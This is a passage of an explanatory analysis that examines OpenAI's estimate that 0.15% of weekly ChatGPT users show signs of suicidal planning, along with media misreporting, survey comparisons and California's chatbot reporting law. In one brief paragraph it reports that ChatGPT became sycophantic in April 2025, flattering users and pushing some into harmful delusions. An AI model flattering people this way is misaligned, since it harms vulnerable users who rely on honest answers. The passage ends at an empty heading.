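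Error rates may also differ between groups. If the classifier works well in English and badly in Hindi, a single correction for all users will be wrong for both languages. Edwards and colleagues advise measuring recall and specificity separately for each group when error rates differ. For ChatGPT, that would mean a larger sample with enough cases in each major language.

Outside checking also has a precedent. The accounting firm EY examined the metrics Meta published for the last quarter of 2021 and concluded that the company had calculated them fairly, according to Sarang's *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results*. Sarang worked for Meta, but EY's findings were public.

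Privacy is a harder obstacle than cost. Meta's prevalence figures leave out private conversations on Messenger and Instagram, and Chatterji and colleagues had software classify ChatGPT messages so that no researcher read them. The audit would require strangers to read very private messages. Asking permission first, as the Ash study did, would be more respectful, but people who agree may differ from those who refuse, and someone hiding a suicide plan seems especially likely to refuse.

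## How 0.15% became "more than a million"

The 0.15% is a share of users, so the 1.2 million figure depends on ChatGPT's user count as well as on the accuracy of OpenAI's software. Altman announced the user count separately, on 6 October 2025 at OpenAI's conference for software developers, and *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (Willison, 2025) recorded it as "800m+".

Both inputs are rough. If OpenAI rounded its percentage to two decimal places, the true figure could be between 0.145% and 0.155%, which gives 1.16 to 1.24 million people out of 800 million users. The user count is also given only as "800m+", with no upper limit.

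The vaguer phrase "more than a million" is safer than "1.2 million". With 800 million users, it is true as long as the share is above 0.125%. If OpenAI missed no cases, one in six of the people it counted would have to be false alarms for the total to fall to a million. But the phrase would be false if the specificity were 99.9%, because the total would then be about half a million at the recall rates considered above.

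### Newer user counts, same percentage

OpenAI has updated its user count several times since then. In February 2026, *An update on our mental health-related work* (OpenAI, 2026) put it at more than 900 million people a week. Applying the 0.15% rate to 900 million gives 1.35 million. NPR reached the same figure in August, on the condition that 900 million "is an accurate count".

By August the count was also out of date. CTV News reported on 31 July that OpenAI had passed 1 billion "active users", but the announcement it quoted did not specify whether these were weekly users. More people use a service in a month than in a week, so multiplying a monthly count by a weekly share would give too high a number. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, a post about its advertising business, did specify more than 1 billion *weekly* users.

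The count then rose quickly. OpenAI announced more than 1.2 billion weekly users at its developer event in late September, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (IT之家, 2026). Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, gave the same figure on 2 November and said ChatGPT had gained 200 million users in two months (*OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据*, IT之家, 2026). *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) puts the most recent count, from a press briefing on 2 December, at still about 1.2 billion.

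| When OpenAI gave the count | Weekly users | 0.15% of that number |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | More than 800 million | 1.2 million |
| February 2026 | More than 900 million | 1.35 million |
| Mid-2026 | More than 1 billion | 1.5 million |
| September to December 2026 | About 1.2 billion | 1.8 million |

Only the first row combines a percentage and a user count from the same month. The others are based on the assumption that the share of users who write about suicidal plans or intent has stayed the same since October 2025, even as the audience grew by half.

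That is a big assumption. Suppose the original 800 million users went on as before. If none of the 400 million newcomers wrote anything explicit about suicide, the total would still be 1.2 million and the share would fall to 0.10%. If the newcomers were twice as likely to do so as the original users, the total would be 2.4 million and the share 0.20%.

The weekly share could have risen or fallen. Some of the growth may come from people who use ChatGPT only at work and would be less likely to confide in it, which would lower the share. At the September event, OpenAI said that more than 35 million people a week were using Codex, its programming tool, and ChatGPT Work. But the company also said in July that people use its technology "more deeply" as they gain confidence in it. Someone who talks to ChatGPT every day has more occasions to mention suicide than someone who opens it once a week,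 so heavier use could raise the share even if nobody's state of mind had changed.

A journalist writing today would therefore do better to write "more than a million" than "1.8 million". With 1.2 billion users, "more than a million" would still be true unless the share fell from 0.15% to about 0.083%.

### Accounts and people

OpenAI's February post referred to "people", while its October post referred to "users". An online service can directly count accounts, and perhaps browsers or devices when someone isn't logged in. OpenAI has not explained how it estimates the number of people from those counts.

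One person can have several accounts. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that this is a weakness of Trusted Contact, since a user could switch to an account without a trusted contact. It can also make the count too high, because someone who wrote about a suicide plan in both a work account and a private account would appear twice. The count can also be too low, since a couple sharing an account would appear as one user even if both were in danger.

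Second accounts probably inflate the total only modestly, because a person is counted twice only if both accounts contain explicit signs. Suppose 100 million of the 800 million accounts were second accounts, so that ChatGPT had 700 million users. If nobody had shown explicit signs in more than one account, the total would still be 1.2 million people, or 0.17% of users instead of 0.15%. If a tenth of the 1.2 million accounts belonged to someone already counted, the total would be 1.08 million people.

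A mismatch between the two inputs could matter more. The 800 million was ChatGPT's whole weekly audience, but the 0.15% estimate may have left out some users, such as people who were not logged in. Multiplying the two would then apply the rate for logged-in users to everyone else. If a fifth of the audience fell outside the analysis and never wrote about suicide, the total would be 960,000, not the "more than a million" in the headlines.

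### From a week to a year

At 1.2 million people a week, the yearly total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the same people appear every week, to 62.4 million (1.2 million × 52), if no one appears in more than one week.

The number in between depends on how many weeks a typical person appears in:

people in a year = (52 × 1.2 million) ÷ average number of weeks per person

| Average number of weeks in which each person appears | People in a year |
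|---|---|
| 1 | 62.4 million |
| 2 | 31.2 million |
| 4 | 15.6 million |
| 13 | 4.8 million |
| 52 | 1.2 million |

Neither extreme is believable. Some people write about a suicide plan in only one week, while others come back to it for months. A user like Adam Raine, whose messages OpenAI's system allegedly flagged from December 2024 to April 2025, could be counted in 15 or 20 different weeks. OpenAI could settle this by counting how many different users met its definition over a year, but it has published only the weekly share.

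A yearly count would need a more accurate classifier than the weekly one does. In the previous section's case of 99.95% specificity and 80% recall, 800,000 of the 1.2 million people flagged each week are real cases and 400,000 are false alarms. If the real cases appear in four weeks each on average, they total 10.4 million people over the year. But if the false alarms fall at random, they hit almost entirely new people every week, and the software wrongly flags about 20 million people over the year. False alarms would then make up two-thirds of the yearly count, compared with a third of the weekly one. The yearly share would be lower if the software repeatedly flagged the same people by mistake, such as novelists.

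The weekly estimate also implies a minimum daily average. Each of the 1.2 million people writes something explicit on at least one day of the week, so at least 171,000 of them must do so on an average day. If many write on several days, the daily average is higher.

### How the wording changed

Most outlets kept the number of people roughly the same, but the description of those people got broader. On 28 October 2025, the day after OpenAI's post, *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (Çelebi, 2025) had already replaced planning and intent with thoughts. The line under the headline used an even broader term, "self-harm thoughts", which could include people who want to hurt themselves but not to die.

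Other outlets were more careful. Dawn quoted OpenAI's phrase about planning and intent in full and multiplied correctly, but it attributed the figure of 800 million users to OpenAI's post, which does not contain it. Platformer wrote that 0.15% of users "express suicidal intent", which is close to OpenAI's wording, but its subtitle referred to "millions of people" whose messages suggest emotional dependence or plans for self-harm. Each of those groups is 0.15% of users, or 1.2 million people, so together they total at most 2.4 million, and fewer than two million if more than a third of each group also belongs to the other.

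The BBC's version of the estimate may be the one that later spread furthest. *I wanted ChatGPT to help me*, its November 2025 investigation into harmful chatbot conversations, reported OpenAI's estimate as more than a million weekly users who "appear to be expressing suicidal thoughts". "Appear to be" keeps some of the caution in OpenAI's "potential", but suicidal thoughts are ideation, a much larger category than the one OpenAI had measured.

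Six months later, Engadget included the figure in its report on the launch of Trusted Contact. It described the million users as people who express suicidal thoughts, and wrote that OpenAI had "previously told the BBC" about them. The BBC's article actually credits "estimates" that OpenAI had "released" the month before, meaning the October post, and not a statement to the broadcaster. OpenAI did give the BBC a statement for the same article, but it was about Viktoria's messages and the company's improvements to ChatGPT. Engadget may have confused the two. It also dropped the words "estimates" and "appear to be", which made a rough and heavily qualified calculation read like something OpenAI had confirmed.

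The sentence before it changed the meaning again. Engadget wrote that more and more people were using ChatGPT "as a digital therapist", then gave the million as if to illustrate this. OpenAI's estimate counts people by what they wrote, not by why they opened ChatGPT. A man who mentions a suicide plan halfway through a question about his tax return would count the same as one who asks ChatGPT to act as his therapist every night.

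OpenAI's post launching Trusted Contact in May 2026 contains no estimate of how many people are affected, though readers of the coverage could easily have thought the company announced or confirmed the figure then. OpenAI may have repeated the number to another outlet that month, but Engadget's report is not evidence that it did, since "previously" refers to the BBC's article, which refers to October. The user count was also old. OpenAI had announced 900 million users in February, so an estimate for May should have been 1.35 million, with a note that the percentage was seven months old.

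### Mixing up users and messages

OpenAI put each share of users in the same sentence as the matching share of messages, so it is easy to multiply the wrong one.

The BBC reported that 1.2 million weekly users appeared to be expressing suicidal thoughts and that 80,000 were "potentially experiencing mania and psychosis". The first number is correctly based on the share of users, but the second was calculated by applying the share of *messages* that show signs of psychosis or mania, 0.01%, to 800 million users. The share of users who show those signs is 0.07%, which gives 560,000 people, seven times as many as the BBC reported.

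The same mistake with the suicide figures would turn 0.05% of messages into 400,000 people, a third of the 1.2 million that OpenAI's estimate implies.

A share of messages has to be multiplied by a number of messages. At about 25 messages per user per week, the average from mid-2025, 800 million users send 20 billion messages a week. If 0.01% of those show signs of psychosis or mania, that is about 2 million messages a week, or three or four for each of the 560,000 people. The 80,000 in the BBC's article does not correspond to anything OpenAI measured.

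### No newer percentage

As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a second estimate of how many users talk about suicide, more than a year after the first. Its February post on mental health included a new user count but no new percentage. The company described better ways of testing ChatGPT's answers and an upcoming trusted contact feature, and much of the post was about lawsuits.

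The best opportunity since then was probably OpenAI's first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT, published on 7 October 2026. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2% use the chatbot for more than three hours straight. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a longer account based on Reuters' reporting, adds that nearly half of the teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break stopped within five minutes. Neither account gives the share of teenagers who had written about suicide, although OpenAI evidently has the means to estimate it.

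## How the figure compares with surveys and other counts

OpenAI has published its percentage only once, so judging whether 0.15% is high or low requires outside evidence. Surveys are the obvious first source because they ask people directly.

More than 60,000 people in the United States answered the 2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health. SAMHSA (2026), the federal agency for mental health and addiction services, published these rates for the twelve months before each interview.

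| In the past year | Adults | Ages 12 to 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Had serious thoughts of suicide | 5.3% (13.9 million) | 10.3% (2.6 million) |
| Made a suicide plan | 1.8% (4.9 million) | 5.1% (1.3 million) |
| Attempted suicide | 0.9% (2.3 million) | 2.9% (738,000) |

The middle row comes closest to what OpenAI counted. Teenagers were nearly three times as likely as adults to have made a plan. Rates are also high among young adults. Platformer cited a figure showing that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. The rate for a service with a young audience should therefore be higher than for the population as a whole.

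Most ChatGPT users live outside the United States, in countries where rates of suicidal thinking may be lower. Interviewers for the World Health Organization's World Mental Health Surveys spoke to more than 100,000 adults in 21 countries between 2001 and 2007. About 2% had thought of suicide in the past year, and 0.6% to 0.7% had made a plan, with little difference between richer and poorer countries. Those interviews are about two decades old, which may explain part of the gap with the American figures.

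### From a yearly rate to a weekly one

Both sets of surveys cover a year, while OpenAI's estimate covers a week. Dividing the yearly rate by 52 gives the correct weekly rate only if each person has a suicide plan in exactly one week of the year.

Of every 10,000 American adults, 180 made a suicide plan in the past year. If each of them was planning for only one week, and those weeks were spread evenly over the year, three or four people would be planning in any given week, or 0.03%. If all 180 were planning all year, the weekly rate would be 1.8%, the same as the yearly rate. The survey does not show how long each person's planning lasted, so the weekly rate could be anywhere in between.

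The general rule is

weekly rate = yearly rate × average number of weeks per person ÷ 52

| Average number of weeks per person | Weekly rate if 1.8% plan in a year (US adults) | Weekly rate if 0.6% plan in a year (21-country surveys) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 0.14% | 0.05% |
| 13 | 0.45% | 0.15% |
| 52 | 1.8% | 0.6% |

OpenAI's 0.15% falls inside both ranges. It would match the American rate if people who made a suicide plan were planning for just over four weeks on average, and the lower international rate if they were planning for 13 weeks.

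These matches assume that everyone with a plan tells ChatGPT about it in every week they have one, but many people with a plan don't use ChatGPT to talk about it. If people wrote something explicit in only a quarter of the weeks they had a plan, the American rate would require an average of 17 weeks of planning per person. The international rate would require 52, so everyone who made a plan during the year would have to be planning all year.

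Compared with the surveys, 0.15% looks fairly high for a count that includes only explicit statements to one company's chatbot. False alarms and a young audience could each explain some of that. OpenAI's category is also wider than the survey's, because it includes people who state an intention without having made a plan. At most, that would extend the comparison to everyone with serious thoughts of suicide, who make up 5.3% of American adults in a year. This group could produce a weekly rate of 0.15% if each person wrote something explicit in one or two weeks of the year.

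People may also be more open with a chatbot than with an interviewer. If so, surveys underestimate how common suicidal thoughts are, and a chatbot's conversations would show a higher rate than surveys do even if its users were no more suicidal than anyone else.

### Altman's guess about deaths

Almost seven weeks before OpenAI published its estimate, Sam Altman calculated how many people who talk to ChatGPT die by suicide each week. When the broadcaster Tucker Carlson asked what he worried about, Altman said that 15,000 people a week die by suicide and that about 10% of the world talks to ChatGPT. That would mean 1,500 people a week had talked to ChatGPT and still ended their lives, "assuming this is right", according to The Singju Post's transcript (2025). "They probably talked about it," he added, and ChatGPT "probably didn't save their lives".

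The inputs are about right. Fortune (2025) cited the World Health Organization's figure of about 720,000 suicides a year, which is roughly 13,800 a week. ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users were just under a tenth of the world's 8.2 billion people. If they die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else, that gives about 1,350 suicides a week among ChatGPT users.

The calculation uses no data from conversations. It assumes that ChatGPT's users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else, although rates differ a great deal by age, sex and country. Even if the assumption is correct, the result estimates how many users die by suicide each week, whether or not they discussed it with ChatGPT. Altman's remark that they probably did is a further guess. If half of them did, the number who discussed it would be about 700 a week.

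The guess also rises with the number of users, even if nothing else about them or ChatGPT changes. With 1.2 billion weekly users, the same method gives about 2,000 deaths a week.

Dividing Altman's 1,500 by the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's estimate does not show that one in 800 of them dies within the week, because the 1,500 are not a subset of that week's 1.2 million. Some may never have written anything explicit, and others may have done so months earlier. The two numbers also come from unrelated methods, so neither is evidence for the other.

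### Other counts of conversations

Several researchers have counted how often people bring personal or emotional problems to chatbots. Their results vary from a fraction of one percent to about five percent, mostly because they counted different things.

*Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied two definitions to the same data and showed how much the definition matters. A language model scored 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chat logs, on how central mental health was, whether the person was seeking help, how much clinical language the conversation contained, and how severe the distress was.

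The conservative definition required an identifiable real person who was explicitly seeking help for a psychological problem, and 1,317 conversations (0.21%) met it. The expansive definition included any conversation in which mental health came up, even in passing. It covered 30,394 conversations (4.90%), 23 times as many. A conversation about a novelist's depressed character could count under the expansive definition but not the conservative one.

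Neither definition singles out suicide, but the study is still useful for understanding OpenAI's estimate. OpenAI also had to decide which conversations to count, and that decision can change the result far more than sampling error. With so many conversations, the sampling error on the study's 4.90% was only about 0.05 percentage points either way.

Here too, the classifier's error rates matter more than the sampling error. McBain and colleagues checked their classifier on 370 conversations that two people had read independently, with a third settling their 22 disagreements. Its recall was 87%, its specificity 95% and its precision 67%. At 95% specificity, false alarms alone would amount to nearly 5% of conversations, about the same as the 4.90% that the expansive definition found in total. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction to that 4.90% with these error rates gives a result slightly below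 zero.

Correcting the 4.90% for the classifier's published error rates would give a negative share, which is impossible. Those rates also imply that about a tenth of the 370 test conversations concerned mental health, and that the classifier flagged about 14% of all 370, much more than the 4.90% it flagged in the full collection. It therefore seems to have behaved differently on the two sets, or the test used a looser rule than the final count. Either way, 4.90% is a rough number. The 0.21% must come from a rule with far fewer false alarms, since a specificity of 95% could not produce so small a share. But the published error rates cover only the general label "mental health related", so they do not show how accurate the stricter rule was.

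Two companies have published broader counts of their own traffic. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study of OpenAI's data, Chatterji and colleagues used software to sort messages from roughly a million conversations by topic. They put 1.9% of messages under relationships and personal reflection. The conversations run only to mid-2025, when ChatGPT had fewer users and older models, so the study is a better guide to past use than to current use.

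Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, reported in June 2025 that 2.9% of about 4.5 million Claude conversations were "affective", meaning personal exchanges in which someone wanted relationship advice, coaching, counselling, companionship or romantic role-play. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all the conversations. Most of the affective conversations would have had nothing to do with mental illness or suicide.

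| Count | Unit | What qualified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Users in a week | Explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Messages | Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent | 0.05% |
| McBain and colleagues, conservative | Conversations | A real person explicitly seeking help for a psychological problem | 0.21% |
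| McBain and colleagues, expansive | Conversations | Any mental health content | 4.90% |
| Chatterji and colleagues | Messages | Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |
| Anthropic | Conversations with Claude | Emotional support, advice or companionship | 2.9% |
| Stamatis and colleagues | Conversations with Ash | Suicidal thoughts or self-injury, as judged by clinicians | 1.0% |

Ash has the highest share for suicide because people use it specifically for mental health support. Surveys that ask people whether they use AI for such support give much higher numbers than any of these counts. *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support* (Bodner, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reviews surveys whose results range from 3% to 70% of AI users. Someone who asks a chatbot about anxiety once a year can answer yes to a survey but adds almost nothing to a count of messages.

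### Why public chat logs differ from ChatGPT's own traffic

Anyone can read the conversations that McBain and colleagues studied, so their count is easier to check than OpenAI's. But the conversations are a poor sample of what people type into ChatGPT. As epocrates' *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026) points out, the collection contains only conversations that users chose to make public. Users who know that strangers may read their words have a good reason not to mention a suicide plan. They may also differ from the general public in their interests, their age and what they use a chatbot for.

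The units also differ, because a share of users is not the same as a share of conversations. Suppose 10,000 users have five conversations each in a week, and 15 of them (0.15%, as in OpenAI's estimate) show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If each of the 15 does so in one conversation, that is 15 of 50,000 conversations, or 0.03%. If they do so in all five, it is 75 of 50,000, or 0.15%.

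In the conservative count, only 0.21% of public conversations involved someone explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem of *any* kind, from insomnia to grief. If suicidal planning alone made up between 0.03% and 0.15% of ChatGPT's conversations, it would equal between one-seventh and five-sevenths of that share. The lower end is believable, but the upper end is implausibly high, because far more people want help with anxiety or low mood than are planning suicide. The most likely explanation for a mismatch would be that people hold back in conversations they know will be public, though false alarms in OpenAI's count could also contribute.

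McBain and colleagues recommend that future counts separately report crises, requests for help framed in clinical terms, and broader emotional conversations. OpenAI's suicide estimate would fall under crises. Publishing all three would at least show whether emotional use in general changed along with the crisis figure.

### Rare, common or rising

OpenAI called these conversations "extremely rare", but also wrote that mental health symptoms and distress are "universally present in human societies", so a growing user base will include some people in crisis. The surveys support the second point. If ChatGPT's 800 million users had made suicide plans at the American adult rate, 14.4 million would have done so within a year, whether or not they mentioned it to a chatbot. At the rate in the international surveys, about 5 million would have.

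Critics who point to the absolute number are asking how much responsibility a company has when so many people in danger use its product, and a low percentage doesn't settle that question.

Steven Adler, who led safety-related research and products at OpenAI until late 2024, criticized the company for giving current rates without comparing them with those of earlier months. Without that comparison, readers could not tell whether the problem was getting better or worse. His criticism appeared in The New York Times on 28 October 2025, the day after OpenAI's post.

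Adler had already warned that AI companies are "more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company". Raicu, who directs an internet ethics program at Santa Clara University, quoted this passage in *About Chatbot Psychosis* and noted that the subtitle of OpenAI's post advertised the improvement in ChatGPT's answers.

His objection is strong because OpenAI did compare ChatGPT's answers in conversations about suicide before and after an update, with the 15 August version of GPT-5 as the baseline. To measure the change in real traffic, the company probably had to find such conversations from both periods. If so, it could have calculated the prevalence in August with the same software and definition. If it instead replayed a single set of conversations through both versions, it would have had no earlier rate at hand, but it could still have calculated one from stored chats.

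An earlier rate would have been most useful from the spring of 2025, but OpenAI has not published one. According to Platformer, ChatGPT had become sycophantic that April, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily, and had pushed some of them into harmful delusions. If the share of users showing signs of psychosis or suicidal intent had jumped that month and dropped afterwards, it would have been a warning sign, while a flat share would have been mildly reassuring.

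### What one percentage can't show about causes

Platformer also asked how far chatbots trigger these conditions or make them worse. A single prevalence figure cannot answer this, even if it is perfectly accurate. The number of people OpenAI counts in a week can be broken down like this:

people counted = people who would have written about suicide anyway + people ChatGPT made suicidal − people ChatGPT helped before they reached that point

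OpenAI published an estimate of the total only, not of ChatGPT's effect on it. A total of 1.2 million could mean that ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. It could also mean that 1.1 million people would have been counted anyway, and that ChatGPT drove another 200,000 to suicidal thoughts and helped 100,000 avoid them. If instead 1.3 million would have been counted anyway, and ChatGPT drove 100,000 to suicidal thoughts and helped 200,000 avoid them, the total would still be 1.2 million, but ChatGPT would be doing more good than harm.

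The count would not show some of ChatGPT's effects. A woman who writes that she has chosen a day to kill herself is one of the 1.2 million whether she calls her sister and gets help after talking to ChatGPT or ChatGPT discourages her from calling. Which of these happens matters most, but it happens after the message that puts her in the count.

People who are already suicidal may also turn to ChatGPT because it is free, available at any hour and unlikely to alert their family. This would make suicidal people more common among ChatGPT's users than in the general population even if ChatGPT had not made anyone suicidal, just as hospitals have high death rates because seriously ill people go to them.

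SAMHSA reported that the shares of Americans aged 12 to 17 and 18 to 25 who had serious thoughts of suicide, made suicide plans or attempted suicide all declined between 2021 and 2025. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so young people took it up during the decline. This makes it unlikely that chatbots have caused a large increase in suicidal thinking among young Americans. But the trend isn't conclusive, because many other things changed after 2021, including the end of pandemic restrictions, and a national survey would not detect harm to a few thousand people.

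Comparing randomly chosen groups of users would be much more informative, and OpenAI is well placed to do this because it often releases updates gradually. Suppose that for a week it gave 10 million randomly chosen users a new model and left another 10 million with the old one. At a rate of 0.15%, each group would contain about 15,000 people with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Chance alone would produce a gap of more than about 340 people only one time in 20, so even a change of 3% would usually be detectable. The software's errors would matter less than in a single estimate if they affected both groups equally.

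Even then, the count could rise without anyone being worse off, because people might tell a warmer model about plans they already had. A colder model might lower the count by discouraging people from confiding in it. To measure the effect on suicide itself, researchers would have to follow users afterwards through surveys or medical and death records. The study would have to be very large, since even a group of 10 million would have only about 17 suicides in a week at the world's average rate. Researchers would also need people's permission, and an ethics committee might object to leaving anyone with a model the company believed to be less safe.

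### What California will require companies to report

On 13 October 2025, two weeks before OpenAI published its estimate, California enacted *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) (SB 243), which will require some operators of "companion chatbots" to publish a yearly number connected with suicide. Operators must have a procedure for preventing their chatbots from producing content that encourages or concerns suicide or self-harm. The procedure must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line or similar service, and operators must publish its details on their websites. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

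From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year, and describe their procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal ideation. The first reports should therefore cover 2026. The reports cannot include personal information about users, and the office must post data from them online.

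SB 243 also requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". It does not define these methods or specify an acceptable error rate. Operators must report the number of referrals, but not the result of the measurement.

An earlier draft of the law would have come closer to counting cases. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, it would have required operators to report how many times they had detected suicidal ideation among users and how many times the chatbot had raised the subject itself. It would also have required regular independent audits. A later draft replaced the count of detections with a count of crisis referrals, and the final law does not require audits.

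The number of referrals depends heavily on the chatbot's behavior. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested 17 chatbots with a simulated user who disclosed suicidal thoughts and then refused outside help up to ten times. Every chatbot recommended outside help at first. The least persistent almost always stopped after one refusal, while the most persistent kept recommending it through an average of 9.94 of the ten refusals.

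If 1,000 people had that same conversation with each of these two chatbots, the first company would issue about 1,010 referrals and the second about 10,940, although users had expressed the same thoughts to both. Nepal and colleagues counted any suggestion to contact another person, which is broader than the crisis referrals in SB 243, so the legal counts might differ less. They also found that persistence fell by about half between consecutive versions in both OpenAI model lines they tested, so a company's yearly total could drop sharply after an update even if its users were in as much danger as before.

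The reports will count referrals, not people, so a total of one million could mean a million people with one each or 100,000 people with ten. Operators do not have to disclose how many users they have, and the law does not say whether they should count referrals to users everywhere or only to those in California. So the reports probably won't allow anyone to check the 0.15% estimate.

ChatGPT may not be a companion chatbot under SB 243, which defines one as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. The law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance, as well as some video game characters and voice-controlled speakers.

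Lawyers have read this definition differently. The law firm ZwillGen wrote that it "presumably aims to capture most general-purpose LLMs", or large language models such as those behind ChatGPT. Another firm, Perkins Coie, emphasized the law's narrow focus and the products it leaves out. In *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, the Future of Privacy Forum expected continuing uncertainty about general-purpose products. The legislature's analysis contrasted "general-use models such as ChatGPT" with apps like Replika and Character.ai, which their makers explicitly market as companions.

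ZwillGen's reading fits the text better. The definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not on how a company advertises it. ChatGPT answers in a human-like way, can remember earlier conversations, and by OpenAI's estimate has more than a million users a week who show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Many people use it for productivity, but that is not its only use. The contrast in the analysis is evidence of what lawmakers had in mind, but it describes how companies market their products and includes no statement that ChatGPT is exempt.

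A newer law makes it harder to argue that lawmakers meant to leave ChatGPT out. On 10 September 2026, California's governor signed Senate Bill 1119, known as "Adam's Law" after Adam Raine, who had talked with ChatGPT. According to Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026), it requires companion chatbots used by people under 18 to have crisis procedures for suicidal ideation and self-harm, parental controls and default time limits. Forlini (2026) reported in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that OpenAI took part in negotiations over the law, which suggests that the company expected it to affect its business.

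Adam's Law also brings back outside scrutiny through independent child-safety audits, but it does not appear to change what companies must count. The summary in LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) lists an amendment to SB 243's section on crisis procedures but none to its section on yearly reports. So if ChatGPT is covered, OpenAI's first report to California will give the number of times ChatGPT referred someone to a crisis service in 2026, but OpenAI will not have to disclose how many people received those referrals.

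## Whether people use ChatGPT in place of a therapist

A person can mention suicide to ChatGPT, or even say they intend to end their life, without using it as a therapist.

- A retired man writes it once, at two in the morning, and never raises it again.
- A woman has talked to ChatGPT about her low moods most evenings since the spring. She has never looked for a therapist.
- A student sees a counsellor every Thursday and talks to ChatGPT on the other days.
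- A father stopped paying for therapy in June because ChatGPT costs him nothing.

The man made a single disclosure, the woman gets repeated emotional support, the student uses ChatGPT alongside human care, and the father uses it instead of human care. OpenAI's estimate counts each of them once and in the same way. Only the father has clearly replaced a therapist with ChatGPT. The woman may have too, if she would otherwise have looked for a therapist, but her messages wouldn't show that and she might not know herself.

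The estimate also leaves out many people who treat ChatGPT as a therapist. Someone who works through a divorce with it every night but never mentions suicide is not in the 0.15%. OpenAI's separate figure for emotional attachment doesn't help much either, since people can grow attached to a chatbot they use for company. Researchers have to ask people what other help they have.

### How many people ask chatbots for support

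Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, have twice asked young people from randomly recruited survey panels whether they had used generative AI for advice or help when feeling sad, angry or nervous. In February and March 2025, 13.1% of 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 said they had, according to *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025). In November 2025, the share was 19.2% of 1,009 people, equivalent to about 8 million young Americans, according to *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026).

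The question is broad. A girl who once asked ChatGPT how to calm down before an exam would answer yes.

Regular use doesn't seem to have grown. In the first survey, 8.6% of all young people asked a chatbot for such advice at least monthly, and in the second 8.2% did. Among those who had ever asked, the share who did so at least monthly fell from 65.5% to 42.8%. The overall increase came from people who rarely asked. The wording changed slightly between the surveys, which may account for some of this. About 3% of all young people in the second survey asked every week.

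In the later survey, 63.3% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody that they had used it, while 28.0% had told a friend and 16.4% a trusted adult. Those who kept their chatbot use private may still have talked to someone about the problem itself. A boy might talk to his mother about being bullied, for example, without mentioning that he had asked ChatGPT about it first. Jonathan Cantor, one of the researchers, said in RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) that many young people seem to use chatbots for this purpose without the knowledge of parents or clinicians.

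NPR cited a survey by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, in which 3 in 10 adults had used digital tools for mental health. According to *3 in 10 adults turn to digital mental health tools* in Becker's Behavioral Health, the center polled 1,000 registered voters online in December and counted anyone who had used a self-guided app, website or chatbot. Nearly half of those users, or a little under 15% of everyone polled, had used a general chatbot. Among the tool users, 35% had used something that a health care provider recommended or prescribed, so that group was not avoiding providers.

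Three other surveys of American adults asked about chatbots directly. The polling organization Pew Research Center (2026) and the health policy organization KFF (2026) surveyed adults of all ages. The third, *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026), surveyed people aged 18 to 49 recruited from a commercial online panel.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
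|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, early 2025 | 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 | Ever asked AI for advice or help when sad, angry or nervous | 13.1% |
| RAND, November 2025 | 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 | Ever asked a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| Bipartisan Policy Center | 1,000 registered voters | Ever used a general chatbot as a mental health tool | Just under 15% |
| Pew Research Center | 5,119 adults | Use chatbots for emotional support | 10% |
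| KFF | Adults | Sought mental health information from AI in the past year | 16% |
| Ueda and colleagues | 1,805 adults aged 18 to 49 | Use AI for mental health concerns at least one day in a typical week | 35.3% |

Oddly, the strictest question, about use in a typical week, got the highest share. Part of the reason must be that people who take paid online surveys are younger and more comfortable with chatbots than most. Ueda and colleagues also told respondents that "mental health concerns" could mean anything from personal difficulties to a mental health condition. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* reports 24% for another American sample of about the same size.

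Each of these percentages is therefore weak evidence on its own, but comparisons between groups within one survey are more trustworthy because everyone answered the same question.

### Who lacks care and who already has it

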